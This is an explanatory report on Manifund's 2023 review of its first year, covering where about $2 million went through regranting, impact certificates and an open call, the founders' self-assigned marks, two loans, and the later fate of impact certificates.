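# Manifund's review of its first year, 2023: regranting and impact certificates

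## Manifund in 2023 and what its review reported

Manifund is a small American charity that runs a public website where people propose charitable projects and others fund them. Much of the money goes to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Many of its backers belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. On 18 January 2024, Austin Chen and Rachel Weinberg, Manifund's only staff, published *Manifund: 2023 in Review* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and in Manifund's newsletter, *The Fox Says*.

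The review of Manifund's first year reports where about $2 million went, gives each programme a mark out of ten, and frankly lists what Chen and Weinberg thought had gone badly. It is a self-assessment, since Chen and Weinberg ran the programmes they marked. Two of the three people they thank by name for comments on the draft, Joel Becker and Marcus Abramovitch, held Manifund budgets.

### From a prediction market to a funder

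The charity later named Manifund began as a side project of Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money, called mana, on future events. In 2022 Manifold Markets applied to the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for money to run a "charity prediction market". US regulators had shut down earlier attempts at real-money prediction markets. The founders argued that traders could bet real money without breaking financial rules if winnings could go only to charity, because the money would never come back to the traders. They asked for $1 million to $2 million and listed $500,000 as their low budget.

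The Future Fund approved their low budget of $500,000 around April 2022, as Chen recalls in a later essay, *What happened to impact markets?* The money went to a new nonprofit, Manifold for Charity. That May, Manifold Markets opened the scheme to users, converting every 100 units of play money they gave up into $1 for a charity of their choice.

In the 2022 application's box for other ideas, the founders also wrote that they would like to build impact certificates. They got the chance from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX) and had already run one round of grants through it. Alexander wanted to try a new way of funding projects; Chen thinks he hated picking the winners himself. Chen and Weinberg built the first version of the website in under two weeks, and Manifund proper began in early 2023, when a small ACX round for forecasting projects opened on the site. The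 two married that June. In Manifund's *YC W24 Application* (2023) to the start-up incubator Y Combinator, the founders wrote that Weinberg did more of the coding, while Chen handled marketing, fundraising and communications.

After the launch they had little to do for six months except wait for the forecasting projects to finish. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, then asked whether they would organise regranting like the Fund's, and put them in touch with a donor who has stayed anonymous. Aschenbrenner later held one of the donor's budgets. The timing helped because FTX's collapse in November 2022 had ended the Future Fund, and applicants across effective altruism were waiting longer than usual for answers. When the regranting programme launched in mid-2023, Manifund still described itself as the charitable arm of Manifold Markets.

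Most of Manifund's work in 2023 involved three funding mechanisms. In regranting, a donor gives separate budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who each decide alone which projects to recommend for funding. An impact certificate is a share in a charitable project that pays the investors who buy it if a funder later rewards the project's results. The open call is a public page where anyone can post a proposal for regrantors and the general public to fund.

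### Where the money went

Chen and Weinberg put total funding at $2.06 million for 88 projects. Of this, $2.012 million went to 54 grants and $45,000 to 34 projects that sold impact certificates. The certificate projects made up 39% of the projects but received about 2% of the money. The average grant was about $37,000, and the average certificate project received about $1,300. A single $400,000 award for computing and other costs in research on aligning language models raises the grant average. The other 53 grants average about $30,000.

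Most of Manifund's money in 2023 went through regranting, and certificates were a small experiment. Readers of the review could easily miss this, because it discusses certificates first and Chen calls them Manifund's "most exciting project".

The grants and impact certificates also had different funding sources. Donors with no tie to Manifund supplied $95,000 of the grant money, just under 5%, and regrantors directed the rest. Outside investors supplied $40,000 of the $45,000 for certificates.

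By the time of writing, users had deposited $2.22 million on the site and withdrawn $1.62 million. Of the $2.06 million sent to projects, at least $440,000 was therefore still in project accounts. This is understandable, since several large grants came through in the last weeks of December, but it means that a good part of the year's funding had not yet paid for any work.

By cause, the largest areas were these (the averages are simple division):

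| Cause area | Projects | Money | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 27 | $1.57 million | about $58,000 |
| Science and technology | 9 | $118,000 | about $13,000 |
| AI governance | 10 | $112,000 | about $11,000 |
| Biosecurity | 4 | $97,000 | about $24,000 |
| Forecasting | 35 | $76,000 | about $2,200 |

A project can appear under more than one cause, so adding the rows together would count some projects more than once. Technical AI safety and AI governance together received between $1.57 million, if every governance project also counted as technical, and $1.68 million, if none did, which is 76% to 82% of the total. Forecasting has the most projects and the least money of the five causes because Manifund's two biggest certificate rounds up to then focused on it and funded many small projects.

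### The marks out of ten

| Programme | Mark | What the mark covers |
|---|---|---|
| Impact certificates | 7 | All certificate rounds |
| – ACX forecasting minigrants | 7 | 20 projects, $30,000 in prizes |
| – Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews essay contest | 2 | Certificates for 5 essays |
| – Three rounds still running | none | Chinatalk essays, Manifold Community Fund, ACX Grants 2024 |
| Regranting | 7 | Both groups of regrantors |
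| – Large regrantors | 7 | 5 people with up to about $400,000 each |
| – Small regrantors | 8 | 11 people with about $50,000 each |
| Open call | 6 | 150 proposals |
| Manifold charity programme | 4 | Donations of play-money winnings |
| EA Funds dashboard | 7 | A status page for grant applicants |

Chen and Weinberg don't say what standard they used for these marks, and it is hard to infer one. The two finished certificate rounds got a 7 and a 2, yet certificates as a whole got a 7. The overall mark presumably reflects working software and promise, because Chen's summary is that the programme was working as intended but had not found a market. But in a look back at the first quarter of 2024, Manifund described the team as "less excited by impact certs than before". The marks don't reflect scale either, since a dashboard that one person built in under two weeks scored the same as a programme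 that moved most of the year's money. They make most sense as a record of how pleased the founders were with each effort, given what they had put into it.

Weinberg built the dashboard for EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds that includes the Long-Term Future Fund, an early backer of Manifold. The dashboard reads from EA Funds' records and shows applicants how far their applications have progressed. Manifund took on the work partly to test whether it could act as a software consultancy for other charities. The two organisations also discussed creating a common application form, sharing notes on grantees and merging their financial operations, but had done none of these by January 2024.

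The review gave the charity programme, which Manifund was founded to run, a 4, the lowest mark for any whole programme. Users liked the programme, and many complained loudly when the payments company Stripe asked Manifold to end it. The 2022 application had named that reaction as a sign of success. It had also set numerical goals for the first year, including 10,000 users and $1 million in donations, but the review contains no figures to compare with them. Manifund had meanwhile capped donations at $10,000 a month, which allows at most $120,000 a year. A 4 seems fair, since the founders were keeping the programme going without trying to improve it.

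### Two loans and a bacterium

Manifund also made two loans of $300,000 each, an unusual use of money for a charity. One went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong and was temporarily short of cash. The other went to AltX, a trading firm run by Abramovitch.

Chen and Weinberg write that both loans earned "a nice return" and helped organisations in their network. They don't give the interest rate, length or security of either loan, which matters because the two together equal 29% of everything Manifund sent to projects that year. The AltX loan needed more explanation than it got. Abramovitch's Manifund profile describes AltX as an "EA-aligned crypto trading hedge fund" and lists him as a regrantor. Manifund's first grant had come from a crypto exchange's philanthropic fund, and soon after that exchange failed, Manifund lent to a crypto fund run by one of its own regrantors.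 Chen and Weinberg admit that Manifold's own traders seemed to think the loan was a bad idea. By their account it paid off, but a good outcome is weak evidence that the risk was sensible beforehand.

In the other unusual case, two regrantors, including Chen, used their budgets to invest $40,000 in Lantern Bioworks, a start-up trying to recreate a genetically modified mouth bacterium that is supposed to prevent tooth decay. Because Lantern is a company, Manifund took a SAFE, a standard start-up contract that gives the investor a right to shares later. The founders disclose that they had taken the bacterium themselves.

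Their list of further experiments included income share agreements, in which people who get money for training pay back part of what they later earn. It also included dominant assurance contracts, a form of crowdfunding in which backers get their money back plus a bonus if the project misses its target.

### What the founders thought of their own organisation

Manifund's founders were happiest with the service to grantees. They thought people funded through Manifund got their money faster than at some other EA funders, received more feedback and could more easily reach whoever had made the decision. Manifund had made much the same case in an application to Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, citing its start-up pace, its open records and its founders' own experience as grant applicants. The claim about speed is plausible, since a regrantor can decide without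 a committee, but the review gives no average waiting time to support it. The claim about feedback fits poorly with a later passage, where the founders judge that they had done "only slightly better" on it.

The review's claims about openness have firmer support, because anyone can check Manifund's public pages. Most funders read applications in private, but Manifund published proposals, grant sizes and regrantors' reasons. According to the founders, this had produced the largest public collection of EA grant applications. They also picked some favourable anecdotes. Brian Wang, who was seeking money for research on antivirals, called the live discussion with a regrantor "a breath of fresh air". A possible funder contacted MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, after seeing its Manifund page. Lantern's proposal reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum.

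Chen and Weinberg say they could not really judge the quality of the projects. Regranting exists because the regrantors know more than the people running the site, who are therefore badly placed to assess the regrantors' choices. Instead, they report that almost every grant met at least one of three conditions: someone with special knowledge of the team or the work had vetted it; it was counterfactual, meaning that without it the work would not have happened or would have come too late; or it was an obviously good grant of the sort the Long-Term Future Fund would make. This test is loose, because regrantors often fund people they know, which makes the first condition easy to meet, and a grant that another fund would gladly have made may have changed very little. The founders asked readers whether the assessment seemed right.

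Manifund's team also took some credit for getting funders to work together. They had supplied the website and payments for ACX's grants, the dashboard for EA Funds and the loan for Lightcone. They had noticed that funders in the field seldom ask each other even whether they plan to support the same project.

The review's first complaint is about Manifund's own fundraising. Open Philanthropy turned Manifund down, as did Lightspeed Grants, which it had approached about regranting, and Y Combinator, which it had approached about certificates. Its money came from the Future Fund, the anonymous donor, a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (another backer of AI safety work) and many small gifts. The team had long talked about finding donors outside effective altruism, among technology founders and financial traders, but concedes that it never seriously tried.

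Manifund was also short of staff. Weinberg worked full time and Chen about half time, the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff for at least five programmes. They wanted to hire an engineer and someone to run a main programme. They also wanted a board with more relevant experience, since two of its three members had joined when the charity only passed on Manifold winnings.

Manifund had no real community either. Nobody spent their spare time on its site the way Manifold's users did on Manifold. The nearest thing was a chat channel for regrantors, which was lively for a couple of months and then quieter. The founders wondered whether real money makes people businesslike. Manifund later took a different approach to building community with Mox, its shared workspace in San Francisco. By March 2026, Mox had 183 active members and had hosted 377 events in a year, according to Manifund's newsletter.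 Its community centers on AI safety and effective altruism generally, and did not form on the funding site.

As far as the founders could tell, regrantors also had little contact with projects after explaining why they were funding them. Chen and Weinberg suggested monthly check-ins, or a programme that would support projects in batches, as Y Combinator does with start-ups.

Last, the founders suspected that they were trying too many things at once. That looks right, given that the review's final pages propose making certificates ten times bigger, building a site where anyone could host a contest, persuading wealthy donors to keep $1 million to $10 million a year with Manifund, and becoming the central place where people track their donations. Manifund's *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App*, a funding application from later in 2024, was even more ambitious. It requested $500,000 to support a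 staff of four or five and set a goal for the year of moving between $10 million and $100 million.

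## Impact certificates: the forecasting round and those that followed

A grantmaker has to predict which projects will work, and it loses money when it is wrong. With impact certificates, investors make the predictions and bear the losses instead. Alexander described the certificates to readers of Astral Codex Ten as private equity for charity.

### How a certificate works

In Manifund's first round, a founder posted a proposal and set a price on the whole project by stating how much money it needed and how many shares the founder would keep. A founder who wanted $4,000 for 75% of the shares was valuing the project at about $5,300. Investors then bid in an auction, and if the bids fell short of the founder's minimum valuation, the project got nothing. Funded founders spent about six months on the work, during which investors could trade shares. At the end, judges put a dollar value on what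 each project had done, and a retroactive funder offered to buy the shares at that value. Each shareholder, including the founder, received a proportional part.

OPTIC, a forecasting tournament for university students, is the clearest example. Alexander gave its figures in his results post on Astral Codex Ten in October 2023. Saul Munn, one of its three founders, kept 22% of the shares, and three investors bought the rest. The largest investor, Domenic Denicola, paid $3,306 for about 66%, which values the tournament at $5,000. OPTIC ran a pilot event with 31 competitors and began planning three more. Alexander's final offer valued OPTIC at $9,200, so Denicola received $6,072, a profit of 84%, and Munn received $2,024.

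In theory, this has several advantages over grants. The foundation never pays for a failed project. An investor can back a plan that grantmakers think is impossible, then collect money from them if it succeeds. Grantmakers also save time because investors screen projects first. Investors also have a reason to help the founders, since their own money is at stake.

Certificates could also make dangerous projects look attractive, because an investor shares in the reward if a project goes well but loses only the stake if it does serious harm to other people. Alexander thought this problem especially serious for AI safety and for building the effective altruism community, according to posts collected in Scene Wiki's *Manifund*, an archive of his blog. For the 2024 round, he promised to screen out such projects and said funders would be encouraged not to reward work that could have caused harm,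 even if it turned out well.

### Eighteen forecasting projects

Alexander wanted a low-stakes trial before using certificates for a full round of ACX grants. Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* set out the rules in early 2023. Projects could ask for between $250 and $20,000. As a legal precaution, only accredited investors could buy shares, which roughly meant people with more than $1 million in wealth or $200,000 in yearly income. Lawyers consulted by the Future Fund had said impact markets were legal with that restriction, but Alexander thought the lawyers worked for FTX and didn't fully trust their judgement.

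He committed $20,000 to buying certificates, and an anonymous donor offered another $20,000 if enough projects deserved it. The original plan was to divide a pot among the projects in proportion to their value. Instead, five judges, including Alexander and Chen, put a dollar figure on each project, and the median became the price.

Alexander counted 18 funded projects. The review says 20, but 18 is probably right, since Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* gives the same figure. At the median prices, 17 of the 18 lost money for their investors. Alexander and Chen then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, OPTIC and Manifolio, a tool that works out how much to bet on Manifold, which brought the number of profitable projects to three. Denicola's 84% gain therefore depended on the organisers choosing to pay more than the judges' median.

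| Project | Founder's share | Investors paid | Investors received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality classes, University of Maryland | 0% | $300 | $7,500 |
| OPTIC (Denicola's stake only) | 22% | $3,306 | $6,072 |
| Manifolio | 25% | $4,000 | $6,900 |
| Study of long-term forecasts | almost 0% | $3,000 | $2,000 |

Across the round, investors spent $33,220 on work that the judges valued at $21,125, or $31,125 after the two increases. Alexander called the market inefficient based on those figures. Investors did worse than the comparison suggests, because part of the payout belonged to founders. Munn and William Howard, the founder of Manifolio, were due a combined $4,324. If the $31,125 includes founders' shares, as Alexander's prices imply, investors got back at most $26,801 and lost at least 19%.

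In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Chen objected to the headline figure. The best-funded project, which subsidised betting on the real-money prediction site Polymarket, had raised $8,000, though the judges couldn't see what it added to the many markets already there. Chen pointed out that $7,400 of that came from a member of the founder's family. He argued that this was closer to a founder keeping shares than to an outsider choosing the project, and that without it investors had spent about $26,000. The correction is fair, but the investors' record still looks poor. In his own notes as a judge, Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores*, Chen wrote that his sense of how good investors, himself included, had been at picking winners was "not very".

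The Maryland classes produced the best return by far. Max Morawski expected about 10 students and got 60. He had sold every share for $300, so the whole $7,500 went to his investor, though Alexander invited him to ask for some of his other expenses back. The classes taught rationality and effective altruism and were only marginally related to forecasting. One judge dissented for that reason, and several readers were uneasy that judges from this community had given their top mark to a project that recruited for it. Alexander answered that 60 students was far more than he would have predicted, but nobody yet knew how the students would use what they had learned.

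Judging was rough throughout. Chen thought his dollar figures could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and noticed that he kept looking at what projects had cost when he was supposed to value what they achieved. He also invested in Manifolio, helped raise its price and judged it, while his company stood to benefit from the tool. Alexander disclosed this and allowed it, partly because the round was a test and partly because Chen was still giving away money overall.

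### Two projects the market handled badly

The Base Rate Times presents prediction-market odds in the style of a newspaper. Its founder, Marcel, valued it at $20,000 and found no investors. He built it with his own money, and the judges later valued it at $6,000, which would have placed it near the top of the round. Investors were right to refuse his price, since they would have lost most of their money at the judges' valuation. The problem was that Marcel had to name a price. In a normal grant round, as Alexander pointed out, he could have asked for his costs and probably received them.

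One investor, who had raised $85 million from venture capitalists for his own companies, thought the market had worked properly and blamed the founder's pricing. But he thought Marcel should have been able to sell certificates at the end, since companies that never take outside money can still be sold. Chen agreed and said he would change the rule. The change would solve part of the problem, but it wouldn't help founders with no savings.

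Devansh Mehta's project was harder to value. He was building his own impact market for investigative journalism in India, using blockchain records, and it was unfinished when the judges assessed it. Four of them valued it low. The fifth, Abramovitch, valued it at $50,000 because he thought it had a 5% to 10% chance of being worth more than $1 million. The median was $1,000, while the mean would have been over $10,000.

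Alexander felt he had failed Mehta, because certificates were meant to spare funders from having to predict a project's results. The judges were still predicting, with the usual suspicion of strange and ambitious plans. He offered Mehta and his main investor a choice between $1,000 immediately and a later payment of whatever the finished project was worth, up to $10,000. They would get nothing from the second option if the project failed.

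Waiting longer would help with unfinished work, but the median would still not reflect how strongly the most enthusiastic judge feels. In an ordinary market, a company goes to whoever values it most, whatever the other bidders think. Alexander's round had one buyer with one price, so an investor who saw something most of the judges didn't see had nobody to sell to.

### Seven out of ten, or four?

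Chen and Weinberg gave the forecasting round a 7 and commented, "Everything worked!" Alexander gave it a 4. Chen had suggested a 6 in October, three months before the review.

Manifund's mark was mainly for the process. Its team had taken proposals, run auctions, collected valuations and paid investors, which as far as they knew nobody had done before for charitable projects. Alexander agreed that all of this worked, but he gave a low mark for the choices investors made. A market like this is supposed to find projects that the final funders will be glad to have, and he and Chen often weren't glad, which he called "pretty damning". Chen and Weinberg concede in the review that the projects were probably weaker than those in the first ACX grants round, though the smaller sums and narrower subject may explain some of that.

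Alexander's test seems the more important one. A website that can process certificates is useful only if certificates lead to better choices, and the evidence that they did was poor. It was also limited to 18 projects, six months and a small group of wealthy investors. The investor who defended the market over the Base Rate Times rated the round 9, even though his $2,000 had become $1,489. He argued that venture capital also loses money on most of its bets, and that Alexander had received $31,000 of value for $31,000 without taking any risk. Denicola, who normally gave almost nothing to charity, said the market format had drawn him in. If certificates bring in money that would never have gone to charity, a funder can accept some bad picks.

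Denicola first considered whether Alexander would like a project. One reader therefore suggested that judges publish their first impressions before anyone invests, which might have saved the $8,000 spent on Polymarket. An organiser replied that commenting on the 500 or so applications to a full ACX round would take longer than judging them the old way. He hoped instead that there would be many buyers, so that investors would no longer need to study Alexander's taste.

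### Essays, and why few people took part

Before the forecasting results were in, Manifund tried certificates on Open Philanthropy's AI essay contest, which offered $225,000 in prizes. Here a certificate was a claim on possible winnings. Alexander gave the example of a writer who thinks she has a 10% chance of winning a $50,000 prize, so her certificate is worth $5,000 to her. If an investor thinks her chance is 20%, it is worth $10,000 to the investor, and they can agree on $7,500 and both feel better off.

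Five essays got certificates. Most of the writers Manifund contacted declined, including all the eventual winners, and Manifund had approached Open Philanthropy too late for an official partnership. Chen and Weinberg gave the attempt a 2. Their doubt about the whole idea seems right, because the investor pays after the essay is written, so the money can't help anyone write it. The payment works as insurance for writers, and few of them wanted it.

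Manifund's founders explained the slow uptake more broadly by saying that an impact market needs founders, investors and retroactive funders at the same time. They thought the funders were hardest to find, because most donors want to pay for future work. Good investors were also scarce, since they have to do a grantmaker's job. The system took a lot of explaining, and everyone waited months to learn anything. Investors had also done little to seek out projects or help them. OPTIC was an exception, because its founders contacted their investors for advice, and Denicola found them a speaker from Google's internal prediction market.

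Taxes may have been another obstacle. A reader with a marginal tax rate of about 50% pointed out that he could roughly double his money's effect by making a tax-deductible donation instead. Buying a certificate gave him no deduction.

### The three rounds still open in January 2024

The Manifold Community Fund, which rewarded projects useful to Manifold's users, gave Manifund a chance to change the design. In a May 2024 review of the year's first months, Manifund reported that it had paid $16,000 to 12 projects through the fund, about half of the roughly $30,000 it had planned.

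Most of the changes failed. Judges made offers every month so that founders would hear back sooner, and founders did get useful comments. But each offer covered only the work done so far, and shareholders expected more to come, so nobody sold until the last round. The judges also grew tired of judging. To encourage trading, Manifund added an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price for buying or selling. Users could not bet against a project unless they already held shares, and all prices ended up too high. Letting founders set a fixed price confused people more than the auction it replaced. The best projects had received no money from investors at the start, so Manifund's team concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well.

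The essay contest with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China, offered $6,000 in prizes and, unlike the AI contest, had an official partner. But it attracted no investors. It received fewer submissions than Manifund had hoped, the certificates confused entrants, and Manifund's staff admitted that the contest was about their third priority. After two attempts, the case for certificates on essays looks very weak.

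ACX Grants 2024 was the serious test of impact certificates. Alexander gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects and let applicants he hadn't funded offer certificates. This time there were five possible buyers: the next ACX round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and three of the EA Funds, which pay for work on the long-term future, animal welfare and building up effective altruism. Manifund estimated their combined spending at roughly $5 million to $33 million a year. Anyone could now invest, but returns came only as "charitable dollars", which holders could give to other charities but never withdraw.

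The funders were to pay what they would have given in advance, divided by the chance of success. Suppose a fund would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of success. If the conference succeeded, the fund would pay $40,000 for the certificate. An investor who backed many such projects would break even on average, or make a profit by picking projects better than the fund.

About 140 applicants had expressed interest and qualified, but only 44 had completed the paperwork when the market opened. Investors eventually brought 12 projects up to their minimum funding, investing about $50,000 at a combined valuation of about $200,000. Manifund's staff had hoped for more. They noted that most of the obviously good applications had already received grants, so investors had to choose among the rest, which covered subjects that were hard to compare.

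Halfway through, Manifund tried to make the market more active by recruiting "micro-regrantors", volunteers who each got $500 to invest. It received 26 applications in a few days and accepted 24. The volunteers wrote thoughtful comments, and the 17 who answered a survey rated the experience 3.8 out of 5 on average, though some found the market extremely confusing and some disliked being asked to seek a profit. Manifund called the programme "a huge success", which it was as a way to involve people. But it is evidence against demand for certificates, because the volunteers helped allocate about $17,000 and one donor, Anton Makiievskyi, had supplied their budgets. If Manifund's total includes that money, about a third of the investment in its largest market came from him.

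In a discussion on the EA Forum page *When will ACX 2025 grant applications open?*, a reader named Jason doubted that the payouts would be very informative. He argued that for some projects the funders would know little more after a year than they did at the start, so investors would be predicting other people's guesses. An organiser replied that this depended on how much new information the year produced, and that he wasn't too worried.

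Manifund had told investors to expect prizes in about a year, but in 2025 Alexander was still unsure how to set them. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* that the promise to judge finished projects by the standard for new ones was "meaningless/underspecified", because the projects now had a record to judge. He could ask his experts what the results were worth, or somehow trick them into thinking each project was a new proposal. ACX had also already declined to fund these projects directly, so a strict reading of the rule might often have produced a price of zero.

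That October, in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he announced 42 new grants and said he hadn't got to the certificates yet. There appears to be no public record of a payment by any of the five funders since then. Some may have paid privately, but people have little reason to invest in another market like this if they can't find out whether the buyers in this one paid.

### Chen changes his mind about the method

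By May 2024, four months after the review's plan to expand certificates tenfold, Manifund's team had run all five rounds and still hadn't found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions.

Chen went further in 2026, in *What happened to impact markets?* Nobody had signed up for a session he offered to lead on the subject at a conference whose speakers included Alexander and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who was among the first to propose such markets. Chen wrote that Manifund's plan to prove the idea through small tests "didn't pan out" because small markets aren't worth the trouble. People who can judge young projects well are rare, and coordinating everyone is expensive. He thought language models might lower the cost by helping price unusual assets.

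He now suggests that more charitable founders should start companies. Small funders could buy ordinary shares, and large ones could pay the company for good results or buy in later at a higher price. Company law already settles who owns what. This would reproduce most of an impact market without a new instrument, though it would do little for the many AI safety groups that are already nonprofits. For them, Manifund has begun with calculations in "fake dollars". One of these, *when you donate can matter more than where* (2026), works out what a 2023 grant would be worth if it had bought shares.

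Chen still calls impact markets the best system he knows for coordinating charity at large scale. The five rounds don't support that claim, but they can't refute it either, because none of them was large.

A reader of the post objected that people would have done most of the rewarded work anyway, and that the promise of a reward is a weak incentive when nobody is sure that good work will be paid for. The reader suggested limiting a market to a group such as the graduates of one fellowship, giving successful grantees extra money to spend as they like, or paying generously for work already completed.

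Chen liked all three ideas, but he warned that a narrow market eventually becomes a prize, and he hoped for one system that covers every cause. He said Coefficient Giving was already making large, flexible grants to organisations that had done well, though ideally their early backers would be repaid too. Manifund had little money for large rewards. His reply addressed the remedies but not the objection about counterfactual value. An organiser had conceded that objection after the forecasting round, writing that most of those projects would have happened without the market, with ACX covering their costs through ordinary grants.

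## Regranting and the open call

Regranting could use the website and payment system Manifund had built for certificates. Chen and Weinberg also hoped that regrantors and their grantees would later join certificate markets as investors and founders.

### From donor to grantee

Manifund announced the programme on 5 July 2023 and described how it would work. A donor gives to Manifund, a charity, and divides the gift among regrantors. A regrantor finds a project, usually by talking to the person who runs it, and publishes a note explaining the grant. Alternatively, someone posts a proposal on the site and regrantors decide whether to fund it. Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legal, genuine and consistent with the charity's mission. If they approve it, the money goes into the recipient's Manifund account, ready to withdraw. Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks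 from the first conversation.

Manifund kept the right to veto any grant but promised to "strongly defer to regrantors' judgement". It would not fund political campaigns. It allowed regrantors to fund their own projects but reviewed those grants more closely.

Manifund took most of its regranting model from the FTX Future Fund, which had given more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars in 2022. In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) called regranting the model they were most excited about. They said they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects it funded, and that it took less than half as much staff time per dollar as their open call. They also reported that more than half of the regrantors had not yet made any grants, while a few very active ones had spent their whole budgets and received more. Manifund saw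 much the same pattern a year later.

Manifund changed some of the Future Fund's practices. It named the regrantor behind every grant, whereas the Future Fund had kept its list of regrantors private. It also let anyone add money to a regrantor's budget. Manifund's regrantors were volunteers because Chen suspected that the Future Fund had created bad incentives by paying regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants.

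Manifund also did not adopt a Future Fund rule that might have helped. The Future Fund had warned that it was less likely to approve grants to organisations that EA funders already supported, because it mainly wanted to fund new things. Several of Manifund's largest 2023 grants went to such organisations.

### The case for letting individuals decide

In the review, Manifund gives four arguments for regranting. The first is speed, which mattered more after FTX's collapse. Gavriel Kleinwaks, the only regrantor focused on biosecurity, gave $41,700 to a project preparing a proposal for the UK government. The deadline was in October, and her budget could cover the whole cost.

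The founders also argue that regrantors know things about people that an application wouldn't show. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave $100,000 to a project led by Jesse Hoogland, whom he had mentored. Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR.AI, gave $10,500 to another former mentee, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, to write introductory material on a branch of learning theory. This personal knowledge is the main attraction of regranting, but funding people you know can look like favouritism to outsiders. Publishing the reasons for a grant helps, because readers can at least see the connection. Joel Becker, another regrantor, found the project that Kleinwaks funded but did not fund it himself because of a conflict of interest.

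The third argument is that donors who trust a particular expert can let that expert choose the grants, without giving to a large fund or studying every project themselves. In 2023, D was almost the only donor who wanted this. Manifund had hoped that good grants would attract more money to regrantors' budgets, but individual donors mostly chose specific projects. Becker noticed only one person, Cullen O'Keefe, giving to the budgets.

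Finally, regranting can grow by adding regrantors. That mattered to the Future Fund, which hoped to give away between $100 million and more than $1 billion a year. Chen and Weinberg concede that it mattered less to Manifund, which was short of money.

### Large and small regrantors

The founders met donor D in May 2023. D had liked the Future Fund's programme, had about $1.5 million to spend that year, and wanted to choose the regrantors personally. Chen and Weinberg thought D's five regrantors were too few for a good discussion, so they added a second group, which they funded mainly with Manifund's own grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

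| | Large regrantors | Small regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 11 |
| Budget for each | up to about $400,000 | about $50,000 |
| Total pool | $1.4 million | $400,000 |
| Grants initiated | 5 | 11 |
| Grants supported | 15 | 41 |
| Founders' mark | 7 | 8 |

The small and large regrantors both started one grant per person, but the small regrantors started one for every $36,000 in their pool and the large regrantors one for every $280,000.

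Chen and Weinberg think the large regrantors were too busy. D had picked people with excellent credentials, and $400,000 wasn't enough to justify much of their time. The large regrantors made fewer grants and talked less with the other regrantors. The Future Fund had tried to avoid this problem by favouring people without easy access to money, and had warned that many of the people it most admired would get no budget.

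Hubinger was the exception, making nine of the group's 15 grants, all nine in technical AI safety. Manifund raised his budget and that of Marcus Abramovitch, one of the most active small regrantors, by $50,000 each that summer, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*.

The smaller budgets let Manifund bet on people with little or no record as grantmakers. Some did nothing or dropped out, as the founders had expected. Others looked for work to fund. Becker and Renan Araujo, for example, invited nine people with ties to China to apply for scholarships of $2,400 to $4,800 for research on AI safety or governance.

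Both founders also had $50,000 budgets. An anonymous commenter on the launch announcement objected that Weinberg was young, had no record as a grantmaker and was Chen's partner, and called the arrangement "kind of corrupt". Chen answered that the founders needed to make real grants to understand the product they were building. Other readers thought $5,000 or $10,000 would have been enough for that, but Chen replied that $10,000 was about the size of one grant. Testing the site is a reasonable purpose, but the 8 out of 10 for small regrantors probably covers some of the founders' own choices.

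D reviewed the programme in September and thought the grants were somewhat better than expected. This is encouraging, but D had picked the large regrantors and so was partly judging that choice.

### Unspent budgets and two refused grants

A reader named Ozzie, who had worked with the Long-Term Future Fund, commented on the launch announcement that regrantors might not spend much of their money. Chen replied that this was already one of his main concerns.

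A week later, regrantors had committed about $70,000. In *What we're funding (week 1)* (2023), Austin Chen blamed the slow start on busy schedules, the time it took to write up grants, and "funder chicken", in which everyone likes a project but waits for somebody else to pay. Manifund held an evening workshop to get the write-ups done. Over the next three weeks, regrantors made more than $600,000 in new commitments. About half of that was a $310,000 joint grant to Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

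Until the last couple of weeks of the year, much of the large regrantors' pool looked likely to go unspent. Then Hubinger, Gleave and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, recommended enough grants to use up their budgets. Together the regrantors offered more than Manifund had, so Manifund refused two grants that it would normally have approved. Chen and Weinberg apologised to the two applicants for possibly raising false hopes.

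The founders doubted that the best opportunities had all appeared in late December. Regrantors could probably have made the same grants sooner or found better ones earlier in the year. The deadline encouraged them to wait. It was another practice Manifund took from the Future Fund, whose budgets also expired after six months.

Chen and Weinberg don't explain how regrantors could offer money that wasn't there, but it seems to have happened because their combined limits exceeded the pool. Five people could each recommend about $400,000, or $2 million in total, from a pool of $1.4 million. After Leopold Aschenbrenner used $400,000 on a single set of projects, about $1 million was left for the other four, whose limits came to $1.6 million before Hubinger's was increased.

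The small budgets also totaled about $550,000, more than their $400,000 pool. The founders say they set these budgets with inactive regrantors in mind, so they probably exceeded the pool on purpose. This keeps money from sitting idle when some regrantors don't use their share, but the pool runs short if a deadline makes everyone spend at once.

### The open call

Manifund opened its site to public proposals mainly to give regrantors more to choose from, and it received 150. About 40 donors with no tie to Manifund gave a total of $95,000 through the open call.

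The donations pleasantly surprised the founders, though a few people gave most of the money. Dylan Mavrides gave $25,000 to the AI safety researcher Joseph Bloom, more than a quarter of the total. The review's list of the ten biggest individual donors adds up to $100,740, more than the open call raised from everyone, so the list presumably includes gifts to regrantors' budgets or money spent on certificates.

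Regrantors remained the main source of money for the most successful proposals. MATS raised $190,000 from eight sources, but $150,000 of that came from Tristan Hume, a regrantor who worked at Anthropic. Chen spent half his regranting budget on open-call proposals, including Lantern Bioworks and Neuronpedia, a website for studying the inner workings of AI models.

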